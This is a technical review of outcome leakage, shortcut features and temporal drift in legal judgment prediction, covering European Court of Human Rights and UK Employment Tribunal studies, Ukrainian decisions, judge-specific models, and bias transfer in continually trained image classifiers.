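Better-looking explanations may also be a poor guide to whether a correction has worked. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained LegalBERT on the Court's cases with an added penalty meant to weaken social stereotypes. Gaps between applicants of different genders and ethnicities did not shrink, but in all five training runs the words ranked as most important became less able to reproduce the prediction by themselves. A penalty built from randomly shuffled word pairs had the same effect, so the change had nothing to do with stereotypes. The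 experiment did not involve paragraph numbers or stock phrases, but it is a reason to trust direct tests, such as deleting the numbers or inserting "represented", more than a modest rise in agreement with an expert.

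## UK Employment Tribunal decisions: phrases that reveal the outcome

A judge writes down the facts of a case after deciding it, so the facts section of a judgment is a doubtful input for predicting the result. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) describes how each side tells its own story and revises it to answer the other's, and how witnesses may contradict their earlier statements at the hearing. The court then chooses between the versions and writes up only what bears on the legal rules it considers relevant. If the judge did not believe the claimant, the judgment may state as a fact that the claimant "failed to" prove something, which nobody could have entered into a prediction system before the hearing.

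Outcome leakage of this kind is harder to remove than a passage on compensation, because it can run through the whole account.

### Forecasting a result and classifying a finished judgment

*Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) uses "forecasting" for predictions from documents that existed before the decision, and "classification" for predictions from text that a court wrote afterwards. Splitting the data by date doesn't turn classification into forecasting. Chalkidis and colleagues tested their human rights models on newer cases than they had trained on, but every test text still came from a finished document. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2022) also distinguishes outcome identification, where a system only finds the verdict in the text.

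Very little of the published work forecasts court decisions. Medvedeva and McBride checked 171 papers that claimed to predict them and found only 12 with suitable data. Those 12 reported accuracies between 56% and 79%, while many of the others reported more than 90%.

Medvedeva and colleagues measured the difference using documents from the European Court of Human Rights. When the Court asks a government to respond to an application, it publishes a summary of the applicant's account with questions for the government, often years before the judgment. The researchers trained one set of models on these summaries and another on the facts sections of the finished documents, using the same cases for both. For each test year, they trained the models on cases from 2000 up to the year before. The table gives macro-F1, out of 100, for a linear model based on short word sequences and for H-BERT, a network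 that encodes each paragraph separately and then combines the encodings.

| Test year | Linear, finished text | Linear, early summary | H-BERT, finished text | H-BERT, early summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 75 | 64 | 82 | 66 |
| 2017 | 78 | 65 | 84 | 66 |
| 2018 | 78 | 66 | 83 | 67 |
| 2019 | 79 | 65 | 92 | 64 |
| 2020 | 62 | 61 | 56 | 60 |

Up to 2019, the classifiers scored 11 to 28 points higher on the finished text than on the early summaries. H-BERT clearly beat the linear model on the finished text but hardly at all on the summaries. Length doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of text. When the researchers cut the finished facts sections to the length of the summaries, the linear model scored 83 for 2019 and 77 for 2018, about as well as before.

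Leakage explains only part of the gap, though. The summaries give only the applicant's side, so they lack facts that the government later supplied. The layout artefact in the Court's documents may also have contributed, because Medvedeva and colleagues too counted some inadmissible applications as non-violations. The linear model's 100 strongest features averaged 2.5 words on finished text and 1.4 on the summaries, which is consistent with a reliance on stock phrases in the finished text.

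In the 2020 results, scores on finished text fell sharply, while scores on the summaries of the same cases fell only slightly. Medvedeva and colleagues looked for changes in length, vocabulary, format and the mix of states, but found no explanation. H-BERT recognised 92% of the non-violations but only 38% of the violations. One would expect this if violation judgments had taken on some wording that used to mark non-violations, but the study did not test this.

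### 33,158 employment claims

Researchers can't easily repeat this comparison for the UK Employment Tribunal, which decides disputes between workers and employers, because the parties' claim and response forms are largely inaccessible. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for leakage inside the judgments and measured the effect of removing it.

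Each example in the dataset is a single claim, because one judgment may uphold a claim for unpaid wages and reject another for discrimination. The dataset contains 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. The claimant won 39.5% of the claims and lost 48.8%. The remaining 11.7% had an outcome classed as "other", such as an order for more evidence. A human expert read the full judgments to label the 1,128 test claims, and a language model labelled the 32,030 training claims.

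The classifiers' input was a summary of the facts, typically about 80 tokens long, and a description of the claim such as "discrimination due to age", not the full judgment. Two PhD students specialising in employment law predicted the test outcomes from the same input. They also marked claims where the text revealed the outcome, and 289 claims, or about a quarter, were marked by at least one of them.

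All the trained classifiers except one did better on those 289 claims than on the rest. The exception used only single words, perhaps missing phrases that reveal the outcome, such as "was unfairly dismissed". This comparison alone can't show that such phrases caused the better scores, since those claims may have been easier in other ways.

The best of the simple models used the 5,000 most frequent three-word phrases. It scored them by TF-IDF, which gives a phrase a higher score if it is frequent in a text and a lower one if it is common across the collection. The classifier was linear, so each phrase had one weight per outcome that could be inspected. Watson and colleagues asked DeepSeek, a large language model, whether each phrase could plausibly disclose the result. It flagged 200 of the 5,000, including "claimant failed to" and "sought to amend". The flagged phrases were more likely than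 the others to have very large weights.

### The three interventions

Watson and colleagues then changed what the phrase model could use.

| Phrases in training | Phrases at test time | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged | Only the 200 flagged | 56.07 |
| All | All except the 200 | 60.85 |
| All except the 200 | All except the 200 | 61.62 |

The two legal experts scored about 51.

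The 200 flagged phrases alone are enough to achieve much of the full model's score. A classifier that always answered "loss" would get a macro-F1 of about 22 at the dataset's overall class shares. The full model scores about 40 points higher than that, and the model trained only on the phrases scores about 34 points higher. But Watson and colleagues don't report a model trained on 200 other phrases of similar frequency, so it is hard to know how much of the 56.07 comes from leakage and how much any 200 common phrases would have achieved.

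Removing the flagged phrases at test time lowered the full model's score by only 1.42 points, whereas removing paragraph numbers lowered the human rights network's score by about 30. If these were points of accuracy, the 1.42-point drop would correspond to about 16 of the 1,128 test claims, and the 0.65-point drop after retraining to about seven. The study gives no margins of error for such small differences. The large weights are better evidence that the model relies on outcome-revealing cues than the test-time drop, which Watson and colleagues read as proof.

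Both results make sense if other phrases carry overlapping information. Suppose two phrases always occur together, and 95% of the texts containing them are wins. A simple two-outcome classifier whose weights start at zero gives each phrase half of the total weight of 2.94, or 1.47. Deleting one phrase at test time lowers the predicted probability of a win from 95% to 81%, so the prediction is still "win". If the classifier is retrained without that phrase, the other gets the full weight and the probability returns to 95%, so retraining can recover some of the performance lost through deletion at test time.

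Three-word phrases from the same passage often overlap. For example, "the claimant failed to prove" contains "the claimant failed", "claimant failed to" and "failed to prove". If only the middle phrase is on the list, a model may learn nearly the same thing from the other two. The overlapping information could equally be legitimate, such as the kind of claim or the claimant's length of service. Watson and colleagues conclude that the retrained model extracts "genuine legal signals", but a score of 61.62 is compatible with either explanation.

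Beating the experts doesn't settle this either. The experts read the same summaries, giveaways included, but had not learned from 32,030 labelled claims how often each kind succeeds. The metric may also have put them at a disadvantage. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (Xie, Steffek and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same tribunal, compared models with two experts on whole cases. The experts won, with an average F-score (weighted by class size) of 67.2 against 56.4 for the best model, but they identified none of the few "other" cases correctly. In Watson and colleagues' test, that class makes up a third of the macro-F1 score. If their experts had also scored zero on it, their result of 51 would mean an average F1 of about 77 on wins and losses.

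### Which phrases give the result away?

The experiments depend on the list of 200 phrases, and lawyers don't agree on what belongs there. A law professor and a law PhD candidate each judged 30 phrases without seeing DeepSeek's answers. They agreed with each other on 22 of them (73%). DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. Watson and colleagues argue that the list doesn't have to be precise as long as it contains enough of the strong cues. That is reasonable for the deletion tests, but it is a weaker defence of the model trained on the 200 phrases alone, because any legitimate phrases on the list make leakage look more powerful than it is.

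At least one strong phrase on the list, "unauthorised deduction from", looks legitimate. It pushed predictions towards a win, but unauthorised deduction from wages is a standard type of claim, and workers can put those words on the claim form before any judge has seen the case. If such claims often succeed, a forecaster should use that fact. "Claimant failed to" is ambiguous. It may introduce a tribunal's finding, such as that the claimant failed to prove discrimination, or an undisputed event, such as the claimant failing to attend a meeting. Three words are too few to tell these apart, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

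The list will also have missed some leakage. Xie and colleagues print the summary of a redundancy case that the claimant won. It gives his age as 70, his service as "8 complete years" and his pay as £496 a week. A statutory redundancy payment is calculated from age, complete years of service and weekly pay, so a judge about to award one had good reason to set them out. These details don't state the result, but their presence together may still predict it.

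### Summaries written by a language model

To produce the summaries, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 the full text of each decision and asked in a single prompt for the facts, claims, outcome and reasons as separate items. The published prompt relies on the model to keep these items apart. It contains no explicit instruction to exclude statements of the outcome from the facts, although Watson and colleagues describe the prompting as designed to do so. Xie and colleagues warn that a judge's choice of words may reveal the result, and that both models and experts may have picked up on this.

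DeepSeek wrote the claim descriptions, also from the judgments. If it words a claim slightly differently when the claim has succeeded, a classifier can learn the difference. Expert labels on the test claims don't guard against this, because the same wording appears in the test input. Separately, errors in the training labels add noise, and Grunenwald and colleagues found that noisier labels made classifiers rely more on a planted feature.

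Work on US court opinions shows how leakage can survive a careful clean-up. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), Spangher, Huang and colleagues used a language model to extract the facts from federal opinions. At first, the extracted facts included verdicts and awards of back pay. The researchers revised the procedure until a second model, which had to name the winner from the facts alone, found no genuine leaks. A word-frequency check then found more, including template sentences about sending a case back and standard settlement language. The second model had missed them because it examined one text at a time, and the pattern was visible only across many. DeepSeek's audit of the tribunal phrases could have missed cues for a similar reason, since it judged whether a phrase sounded revealing without seeing how often the phrase appeared with a win.

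Spangher and colleagues also tested how well the tone of the facts predicts the outcome. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. For opinions after a trial, where the judge had written the findings after deciding, tone alone gave an AUC of 0.718 in one group of cases and 0.656 in another. At an early stage, where the facts came from the plaintiff's complaint, the AUCs were only 0.573 and 0.538. Tribunal judgments are closer to the post-trial opinions, so the tone of the summaries seems likely to reveal something about the outcome too.

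Extraction can also create a leak that was not in the source. A hand check of 20 extracted accounts from one group of US cases found that the model had invented five. The source documents were short forms that contained no facts, and four of the five had the positive label. Removing 2,639 suspect cases lowered the AUC of a word-based classifier from 0.740 to 0.719 but hardly changed that of a large network. The tribunal data are probably less exposed to this problem, because Xie and colleagues excluded one-page decisions and cases where GPT-4 found little to extract.

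### What removing the phrases cost

Retraining from scratch without the 200 phrases lowered performance by only 0.65 points, so a developer who distrusts them has little reason to keep them. The phrases were easy to remove from this model because each has its own weights, and deleting a phrase from the input takes those weights out of use. Watson and colleagues also tested a classifier built on DistilBERT sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a whole text, but they report no deletion experiment on it. No single number in an embedding corresponds to "claimant failed to", so a developer would have to change the text, and the rest of the sentence might still imply the same thing.

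Watson and colleagues did not try to correct a trained model by training it further. Their test-time deletion comes closest, since removing a phrase from the input of a linear model has nearly the same effect as setting the phrase's weights to zero. Continuing to train the old model on cleaned text without weight decay would instead leave the weights of the removed phrases unchanged, as in the one-phrase example.

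## Court decisions in date order: what changes and what carries over

Courts and the way they write change over the years. Researchers can study both changes by training a classifier on decisions from some periods and testing it on decisions from others. This comes closer to showing whether spurious correlations persist than a single round of training on tribunal judgments does, although these experiments measure little besides accuracy.

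Early tests on the European Court of Human Rights showed that predicting later cases from past ones is harder than a test that ignores dates suggests. When dates were ignored, a simple linear classifier averaged 75% accuracy across nine articles of the Convention, on data where guessing would score 50%. When it had to learn from past cases and predict later ones, its average accuracy was between 58% and 68%. *JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, presents a website that runs a test of this kind in public. The website predicts the Court's future judgments from documents the Court releases early in the proceedings, and shows the predictions next to the actual decisions.

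Accuracy may drop on later cases because the law, the mix of cases or the drafting style has changed, or because an artefact has stopped predicting the outcome.

### Training on legal documents period by period

Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024), in *ChronosLex*, tested whether classifiers cope better with change if they learn from documents in date order. (Santosh also led the 2022 deconfounding study.) Their six datasets come from three collections, and a document can have several correct labels. Four contain UK or EU legislation labelled by topic. The other two contain the same 11,000 or so human rights cases from 2001 to 2019, one with labels for the articles the Court found violated and the other with labels for the articles the applicant invoked. Only predicting the violated articles involves predicting what a court decided.

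To check how much the age of the training data matters, the researchers first split the training documents into an older and a newer half of equal size. They trained a model on each half and tested both models on the same documents, which were more recent than either half. The model trained on the newer half scored better on every dataset. For violated articles, macro-F1 was 47.72 with the older cases and 52.31 with the newer ones. Training on both halves together gave 53.31, so the older cases helped a little.

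In incremental training, a model trains on one period's documents, then continues training on only the next period's. The usual alternative shuffles all past documents together. On a fixed final test set, incremental training beat shuffled training on three datasets, all legislation. The largest gain, from 74.96 to 78.65, was on UK legislation with 18 broad topics. Incremental training did slightly worse on both human rights tasks, which Santosh and colleagues attribute to overfitting to recent data.

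The study then tested five continual learning methods: replay, EWC, A-GEM, LoRA and adapters. EWC penalizes changes to the network's weights, while A-GEM blocks updates that would raise the loss on stored examples. LoRA and adapters freeze the pretrained network and train small added parts.

They also tried three temporal invariance methods, which treat each window of years as a separate domain and aim to reduce the model's reliance on features that work only in some windows. DeepCORAL makes the model's internal representations of different windows statistically similar, IRM penalises differences in the model's performance across windows, and GroupDRO gives more weight to the windows where the model performs worst.

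The table gives macro-F1 on the human rights tasks. In the yearly tests, each model was trained on all cases up to a given year and tested on the next year's cases. The scores for these tests are averages over the years.

| Training | Violated, final test | Violated, yearly tests | Invoked, final test | Invoked, yearly tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 53.31 | 51.38 | 51.93 | 47.22 |
| Incremental only | 52.44 | 49.86 | 50.82 | 46.73 |
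| EWC | 56.25 | 52.79 | 50.01 | 46.60 |
| Replay | 55.87 | 51.82 | 49.31 | 47.46 |
| A-GEM | 54.93 | 51.53 | 49.87 | 46.70 |
| LoRA | 53.76 | 52.54 | 50.31 | 47.09 |
| Adapters | 52.84 | 52.35 | 50.59 | 47.64 |
| DeepCORAL | 50.48 | 45.48 | 48.57 | 40.81 |
| IRM | 51.62 | 48.74 | 49.96 | 45.82 |
| GroupDRO | 51.35 | 46.02 | 49.24 | 45.30 |

Continual learning helped somewhat with violated articles, but with invoked articles all five methods did worse than shuffled training on the final test. Santosh and colleagues write that continual learning did better on every dataset and metric in the yearly tests. For invoked articles, however, EWC, A-GEM and LoRA fell short of shuffled training in macro-F1 in those tests. The gaps are under one point, and the standard deviations are above four.

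The invariance methods had the lowest macro-F1 in the yearly tests but did much better on micro-F1. For violated articles, IRM's yearly micro-F1 was 76.32, compared with 69.30 for shuffled training and 70.43 for the best continual learning method. IRM therefore probably did better on common articles and worse on rare ones. Invariance methods should discourage spurious cues that work in some years and fail in others, but not cues that work every year, as the paragraph numbers did in the older human rights dataset.

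### Did old artefacts cause the poor results?

Santosh and colleagues blame the weak results for invoked articles on spurious features. They say the models picked up the artefacts described in the 2022 study, the artefacts persisted over time, and continual learning could not make the models unlearn them. The one-phrase example makes this explanation plausible, but they didn't test it, since none of their experiments removes a suspect word from the texts or inserts one.

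Their scores don't fit the explanation very well either. If the old cues had stopped working by the test years, shuffled training should have scored lower too, since it uses all the old cases. Yet it scored highest on the final test for invoked articles. If the cues still worked in the test years, relying on them would have raised the scores. The strongest known artefact, the paragraph numbers, was also mostly absent, because nearly all the cases in this collection are admissible. The differences may be noise, since the methods differ by one to three points on the final test and several of the standard deviations are as large.

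A later experiment found an outdated pattern in the output of a model trained with replay, although the model was not a classifier. In *LexTempus*, Santosh and Vuong (2025) trained GPT-2, a small text-generating model, on human rights and EU judgments in date order. Their method adds a new adapter whenever the model's errors jump, which suggests that the texts have changed. They measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. On human rights judgments, their method scored 2.46, compared with 3.22 for plain fine-tuning and 2.45 for replay weighted towards recent documents.

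The two best models cited different cases when continuing a judgment on the legal recognition of transgender people. The replay model cited *Cossey v. UK* from 1990, whose approach the Court had abandoned in *Christine Goodwin v. UK* in 2002. The *LexTempus* model cited *Goodwin*. Santosh and Vuong argue that replay mixes old and new case law without keeping track of their order. They base this on two examples they selected, but the replay model scored higher for factual consistency across 750 new judgments. *Cossey* was good law when the Court decided it, so the example shows the persistence of outdated law rather than of an artefact.

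### Three periods of Ukrainian decisions

In *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) ran a much larger test on real outcomes, using about 428,000 civil and commercial decisions from Ukraine's public register. The decisions fall into three periods: 2008–2013 (before the war), 2014–2021 (after the annexation of Crimea) and 2022–2026 (after the full-scale invasion). The classifier reads the facts section and predicts whether the court granted the claim in full, granted it in part or dismissed it.

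The models were four versions of XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, in base and large sizes, each with either general or legal pretraining. Ovcharov trained each model on one period and tested it on the latest tenth of every period. The scores are macro-F1.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, base | 2008–2013 | 67.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 |
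| | 2014–2021 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 48.4 |
| | 2022–2026 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 60.3 |
| General, large | 2008–2013 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 41.0 |
| | 2014–2021 | 73.2 | 66.4 | 51.4 |
| | 2022–2026 | 68.6 | 64.3 | 59.1 |
| Legal, base | 2008–2013 | 49.1 | 44.7 | 37.9 |
| | 2014–2021 | 60.3 | 58.7 | 46.0 |
| | 2022–2026 | 52.4 | 58.5 | 56.3 |
| Legal, large | 2008–2013 | 54.2 | 45.8 | 42.0 |
| | 2014–2021 | 61.3 | 59.3 | 50.7 |
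| | 2022–2026 | 50.6 | 59.7 | 56.2 |

Ovcharov measures forward loss as a pre-war model's score on pre-war cases minus its score on cases from 2022–2026. The loss was 20.3 points for the general base model and 27.2 for the large one, but only 11.2 and 12.2 for the legal models. Ovcharov suggests that legal pretraining makes representations more stable over time, though less accurate.

But the forward loss reflects both the age of the training data and the difficulty of the latest cases, which are harder even for most models trained on them. Comparing models on the same test is more informative. On the 2022–2026 cases, models trained on pre-war cases scored 13.4 to 18.4 points below models trained on that period. The legal models no longer look more robust in this comparison, and the base legal model has the largest gap.

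Some of the remaining gap may come from a change in the mix of outcomes. Dismissals make up about 22% of the pre-war data but exactly a third of the data for each later period. A model trained on the pre-war data will therefore tend to predict dismissal too rarely in later cases. The general base model's F1 fell most on dismissals, by 21.8 points. Ovcharov attributes this drop to new grounds for dismissal under martial law, which may also have contributed.

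The general models lost almost nothing in the other direction. The base model trained only on 2022–2026 decisions scored 69.3 on pre-war cases, slightly above the 67.2 of the model trained on pre-war cases. Ovcharov attributes this to legal language being additive, meaning that new statutes join the old ones without replacing them, so a model trained on recent decisions learns about both. The experiment doesn't distinguish this from other explanations, such as stock phrases from the early years surviving alongside newer ones.

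### Did the models retain what they had learned?

Ovcharov also fine-tuned single models on the three periods in sequence, without any method to reduce forgetting. In date order, the general base model's score on pre-war cases rose from 65.0 after the first period to 71.2 after the last, and the large model's rose from 70.1 to 71.9. On cases from 2022–2026, their scores rose by 16.5 and 19.0 points, to 59.7 and 60.6. In reverse order, their scores on the 2022–2026 cases fell by 14.3 and 12.2 points. The large legal model's score on pre-war cases fell by 5.6 points even in date order.

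Ovcharov concludes that training in date order eliminates catastrophic forgetting in general models, and recommends the method to anyone who maintains a legal classifier. Updating on recent cases clearly helps with recent cases. However, the scores don't show that the models remembered what they learned from pre-war decisions. General models trained only on decisions from 2022–2026, none of them pre-war, scored 69.3 and 68.6 on pre-war cases. A model could therefore forget everything specific to the pre-war years, learn the task again from later cases, and still score within about three points of the sequentially trained models.

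The sequentially trained models finished with scores of 59.7 and 60.6 on the latest cases, close to the 60.3 and 59.1 of models trained on that period alone. The large sequentially trained model averages 66.5 across the three periods, compared with 65.1 for the best model trained on one period (the general base model trained on 2022–2026), but it was trained on about three times as much data. The study has no model trained on all three periods at once, so we can't tell whether the order mattered or only the amount of data.

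The smaller gains are also no larger than the discrepancies between the study's own tables. The general base model, trained and tested on pre-war cases, scores 64.4 in one table and 67.2 in another. For 2014–2021, the two figures are 66.9 and 64.1. Both tables are described as reporting averages over three runs, and the study doesn't explain the differences. A retention gain of 1.8 points is smaller than these differences, and the gain of 6.2 would shrink to 4.0 if it started from 67.2. The date-ordered results come from two runs per model and the reverse-order results from one.

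Another weak point is the labels. A program assigned them by searching for fixed phrases in the part of each decision that states the result, and the check on this method covered only 273 documents. If courts changed those phrases over 18 years, the program may have made different mistakes in different periods, and some of the apparent drift would come from changes in the labeling errors.

A much simpler model scored higher in all three periods, which raises a bigger doubt. An earlier classifier by Ovcharov, based on weighted word counts, scored 86.5 on pre-war cases, 83.7 on 2014–2021 and 69.3 on 2022–2026, compared with 64.4, 66.9 and 59.1 for the general base network. Ovcharov points out that XLM-R breaks Ukrainian legal terms into three to five pieces and reads only the first 512 tokens, whereas the word-count model reads the full text and can pick up "explicit outcome phrases".

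If that is right, the word-count model benefits from outcome leakage, and its score of 86.5 is weak evidence of how predictable the cases were. Its score fell 27.9 points from the pre-war cases to the latest ones, which Ovcharov treats as further evidence of drift in legal language. But if the model relies on outcome phrases, a change in how judges word their decisions could cause such a drop even if the law stayed the same. The neural models may have used similar phrases when they appeared early enough in the text. The study includes no deletion test that would settle this.

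### Correlations that last as long as an institution

Some correlations recur because the same people or drafting habits stay in place. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) studied this using French appeal court rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. The law gives judges wide discretion here. A language model turned each case into a list of features, such as what each parent had asked for and who lived near the school. Zambrano then trained a separate model for each of 13 judges with more than 300 rulings, and a general model on 11,975 rulings by other judges.

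With random forests (collections of decision trees), the judge's own model scored higher than the general model on that judge's cases for all 13 judges, even though the general model had far more training data. The average macro-F1 was 84.6 for the judges' own models and 79.2 for the general one. With each of two other algorithms, the judge's own model scored higher for nine of the 13.

The advantage may not be entirely due to the judges. Most of the 13 sat in a single city, so a judge's model also learns the local caseload. Each ruling in the test sets concerns one child, but a case can involve several. If siblings were divided between the training and test sets, a judge's model could have been trained on one sibling's ruling and tested on another's. The general model could not have benefited in this way, because its training data excluded the 13 judges' cases.

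In a 2020 experiment cited by Zambrano, a model given only the judges' surnames also predicted outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights with 65% accuracy. But the judge elected from the respondent state always sits on the case, so the surnames also indicate which government the applicant is complaining about. The model may have learned about states as much as about judges.

The strongest claims come from asylum decisions, where Zambrano, Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta found that grant rates varied widely with the judge, the date and the court's location. Their models relied more on these administrative details than on the claimant's credibility or the grounds for persecution. When the researchers kept only six judges, three with very high grant rates and three with very low ones, the model's F1 rose from 89.8 to 93.8. This rise is unsurprising, since choosing judges with extreme records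 makes the judge's identity a better predictor. The finding about administrative details in the full dataset is more informative.

Whether a judge's identity is a spurious feature depends on what the classifier is for. A parent deciding whether to appeal wants to know the likely result, and Zambrano argues that a forecast should include the judge's record because it improves accuracy. This works only if the parent knows in time who will hear the case. The judge's identity is not a proper ground for the decision itself, because two families with the same facts should get the same ruling. Other researchers whom Zambrano discusses therefore treat differences between judges or regions as inconsistency to measure and reduce. French law makes it a crime to reuse judges' names to analyse or predict their professional behaviour, so Zambrano replaced the names with pseudonyms.

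Both views seem right for their own purpose. The danger is that someone builds a classifier to forecast rulings and later uses it to recommend them. A feature that was useful for forecasting would then carry one judge's habits into other judges' cases.

A correlation with a judge's name also lasts in the data only as long as the judge serves. Some of the 13 French judges appear in the data for ten years and others for four or five. Judges at the European Court of Human Rights serve a single nine-year term. While a judge sits, each new batch of decisions reinforces the correlation. After the judge leaves, the name disappears from new cases, so further training is unlikely to change what the model learned about it. This is mostly harmless if the name never returns. The habits of a whole court can last much longer than one judge's time on it.

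Zambrano gives an example from France's highest civil and criminal court, the Cour de cassation. When it rejects an appeal, it typically introduces the appellant's argument with "alors selon le moyen que", but when it overturns the lower ruling, it writes "alors que". Classifiers of this court's decisions have reached F1 scores of 97 to 99, and Zambrano suspects that they detect drafting conventions of this kind. As long as the court keeps the convention, testing a classifier on later decisions will not reveal that it relies on this wording.

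### The missing test

None of these studies follows a specific artefact through successive periods of judgments. They report the classifiers' accuracy in each period, which can't show what a classifier relied on. A stable score could come from sound legal features or from an artefact that recurs every year. A falling score, such as H-BERT's unexplained drop on human rights judgments from 2020, may mean that the law changed or that an artefact stopped being predictive.

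The same problem affects claims about retained knowledge. A model that keeps its score on old cases may also have kept whatever artefacts helped it there. Weight decay would hardly have weakened them in the Ukrainian experiment. The base models had a decay coefficient of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.00002, so each step shrank a weight by at most 0.00002%. Five passes through 120,000 decisions in batches of 16 take 37,500 steps, which shrink an otherwise unused weight by less than 1%.

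The older human rights dataset would suit a direct test because researchers already know its main artefacts and roughly how strongly they predict the label. A researcher could train a classifier year by year, insert "represented" into the facts of violation cases after every update, and count how many predictions flip. A second classifier, trained from scratch on each year's cases, would show how much of the reliance comes from the new data. The Court's layout still separated the labels in the test years, so the researcher would also have to remove the stock opening and the paragraph numbers from the later training cases to test whether the classifier keeps relying on these artefacts once they no longer predict the label.

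## Bias passed between tasks in image classifiers trained in sequence

To test whether a classifier keeps relying on an old artefact, a researcher has to control when the artefact predicts the label. Lee, Jung and Moon (2024) ran this kind of test, mainly on images, in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. Images suit this test because a researcher can add or remove a spurious feature such as colour without changing what the picture shows. Removing every trace of a court's drafting habits from a judgment without changing the rest would be much harder, so any conclusion about court judgments drawn from these results is an inference.

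Their main dataset was CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, which they divided at random into ten tasks of ten classes each. In an unbiased task, half the training pictures in every class were grey and half were in colour. In the most biased version of a task, 99% of the pictures in five classes were in colour and 99% of those in the other five were grey, so a network could rule out half the classes by checking for colour.

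Each comparison involves two networks that learn the same tasks in the same order with the same method. The first task is highly biased for one network and unbiased for the other. The second task is unbiased for both, so if the network that learned the biased task relies more on colour in the second task, the extra reliance must come from the first task. Lee and colleagues also looked for an effect in the other direction by biasing the second task and testing the networks on the first.

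They also compared networks at similar levels of stability, because a network that retains more of everything will retain more bias too. They calculated the average accuracy lost on earlier tasks, minus the average amount by which the network learned new tasks less well than a network without protection against forgetting. A low value means that the method favours stability. They rescaled these values separately for each method, so the same value doesn't mean quite the same thing for different methods, and comparisons between biased and unbiased versions of one method are more reliable.

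### Counting flipped predictions

The main measure is the bias-flipped misclassification rate, the share of correct predictions that become wrong when the tester flips the spurious feature. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 test pictures correctly. The tester then turns the colour pictures grey and replaces the grey ones with their colour versions. If the network now gets 12 of those 80 wrong, the rate is 12/80, or 15%.

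This test is the image counterpart of inserting "represented" into the facts of a human rights case and counting how many predictions change. The share of predictions that change is above zero even for a network that learned only from unbiased tasks, partly because a grey picture contains less information, so the evidence for bias transfer is the difference between the two networks' rates.

Lee and colleagues also used photographs of celebrities' faces. The task was to tell young people from old people, and gender was the spurious feature. They couldn't easily flip a person's gender in a photograph, so they measured the gap in accuracy between men and women within each class and averaged the gaps. This is a weaker measure, because one group's pictures may simply be harder to classify.

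### Why neither stability nor plasticity prevents transfer

Plain fine-tuning, which continues training on the new task with no protection for the old one, carried little colour bias forward. The flip rate on the second task was 11.53% after a biased first task and 10.72% after an unbiased one, a difference of about eight flips per thousand correct predictions. These figures are averages over four runs, and the study gives no margin of error, so chance could explain a difference this small.

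The gap was larger with methods that protect old knowledge, and it mostly widened as Lee and colleagues adjusted a method to protect that knowledge more strongly. They tested replay, EWC (the penalty on changing important weights), Learning without Forgetting (LwF) and PackNet. LwF penalizes a network when its outputs drift from those of its earlier version, and PackNet reserves separate weights for each task. On CIFAR, accuracy on the second task was about the same whether or not the first had been biased, so the extra flips did not come from a network that was worse overall. A much milder bias in the first task also carried over. A biased first task made more difference when the second task had a colour bias of its own, perhaps because the network was already sensitive to colour.

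Backward transfer followed the opposite pattern. When only the second task was biased, reliance on colour in the first task rose most with plain fine-tuning, and the more the researchers adjusted a method towards plasticity, the more this reliance rose. PackNet had no backward transfer, because it never changes the weights it has reserved for an earlier task.

A penalty on change would be expected to produce both patterns. A biased first task trains the network's shared layers to respond strongly to colour. In an unbiased second task, colour is present but uninformative, so training weakens that response, and the penalty limits the weakening, as in the one-phrase example. If the biased task comes second, the penalty instead limits how much the network learns the bias. Without the penalty, training on the second task reshapes the shared layers around colour, so the first task's output layer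 receives a representation dominated by colour. Changing the balance between stability and plasticity therefore tends to reduce one kind of transfer and increase the other.

The ten classes differ from task to task, so a rule like "grey means tractor" can't carry over unchanged, but a general sensitivity to colour can. Lee and colleagues compared the network's internal representations of colour and grey pictures from the second task and found that the two sets were less alike when the first task was more biased and when the EWC penalty was stronger. In the face dataset, both tasks have the same two labels, so the link between "woman" and "young" can carry over unchanged. A stream of court judgments is more like the face dataset, because the possible outcomes stay the same from year to year.

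How much bias plain fine-tuning carries forward seems to depend on the data. In an earlier version of the study, *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (Lee, Jung and Moon, 2023), fine-tuning carried no visible gender bias forward on the faces. *BiasPruner* (Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues, 2025) found a large effect on photographs of skin conditions, where skin tone predicted the diagnosis. A fine-tuned network was 56.6% accurate on the unbiased second task after a biased first task, compared with 72.1% after an unbiased one. The accuracy gap between light and dark skin rose from 0.13 to 0.25.

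Some of that effect may come from a smaller training set rather than from skin tone. Bayasi and colleagues created the bias by removing pictures, so the biased first task had 55% to 75% as many training pictures as the unbiased one. But their results for stability and plasticity match those of Lee and colleagues. After a biased first task, the gap between skin tones on the second task was 0.11 larger with a strong EWC penalty than with a weak one. When the second task was biased instead, accuracy on the first fell by 20.6 points with the weak penalty and 12.7 with the strong one.

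### Ten tasks in a row

Lee and colleagues then trained networks on all ten CIFAR tasks, with either a biased or an unbiased first task and no bias in the other nine. Flip rates on the tenth task were mostly higher when the first had been biased, and the gap was widest at the most stable settings. So bias could survive eight unbiased tasks, even though these contained both colour and grey pictures and training on them could have weakened the network's response to colour. The published comparison covers only methods that protect old knowledge, so it doesn't show whether plain fine-tuning would have retained the bias for as long.

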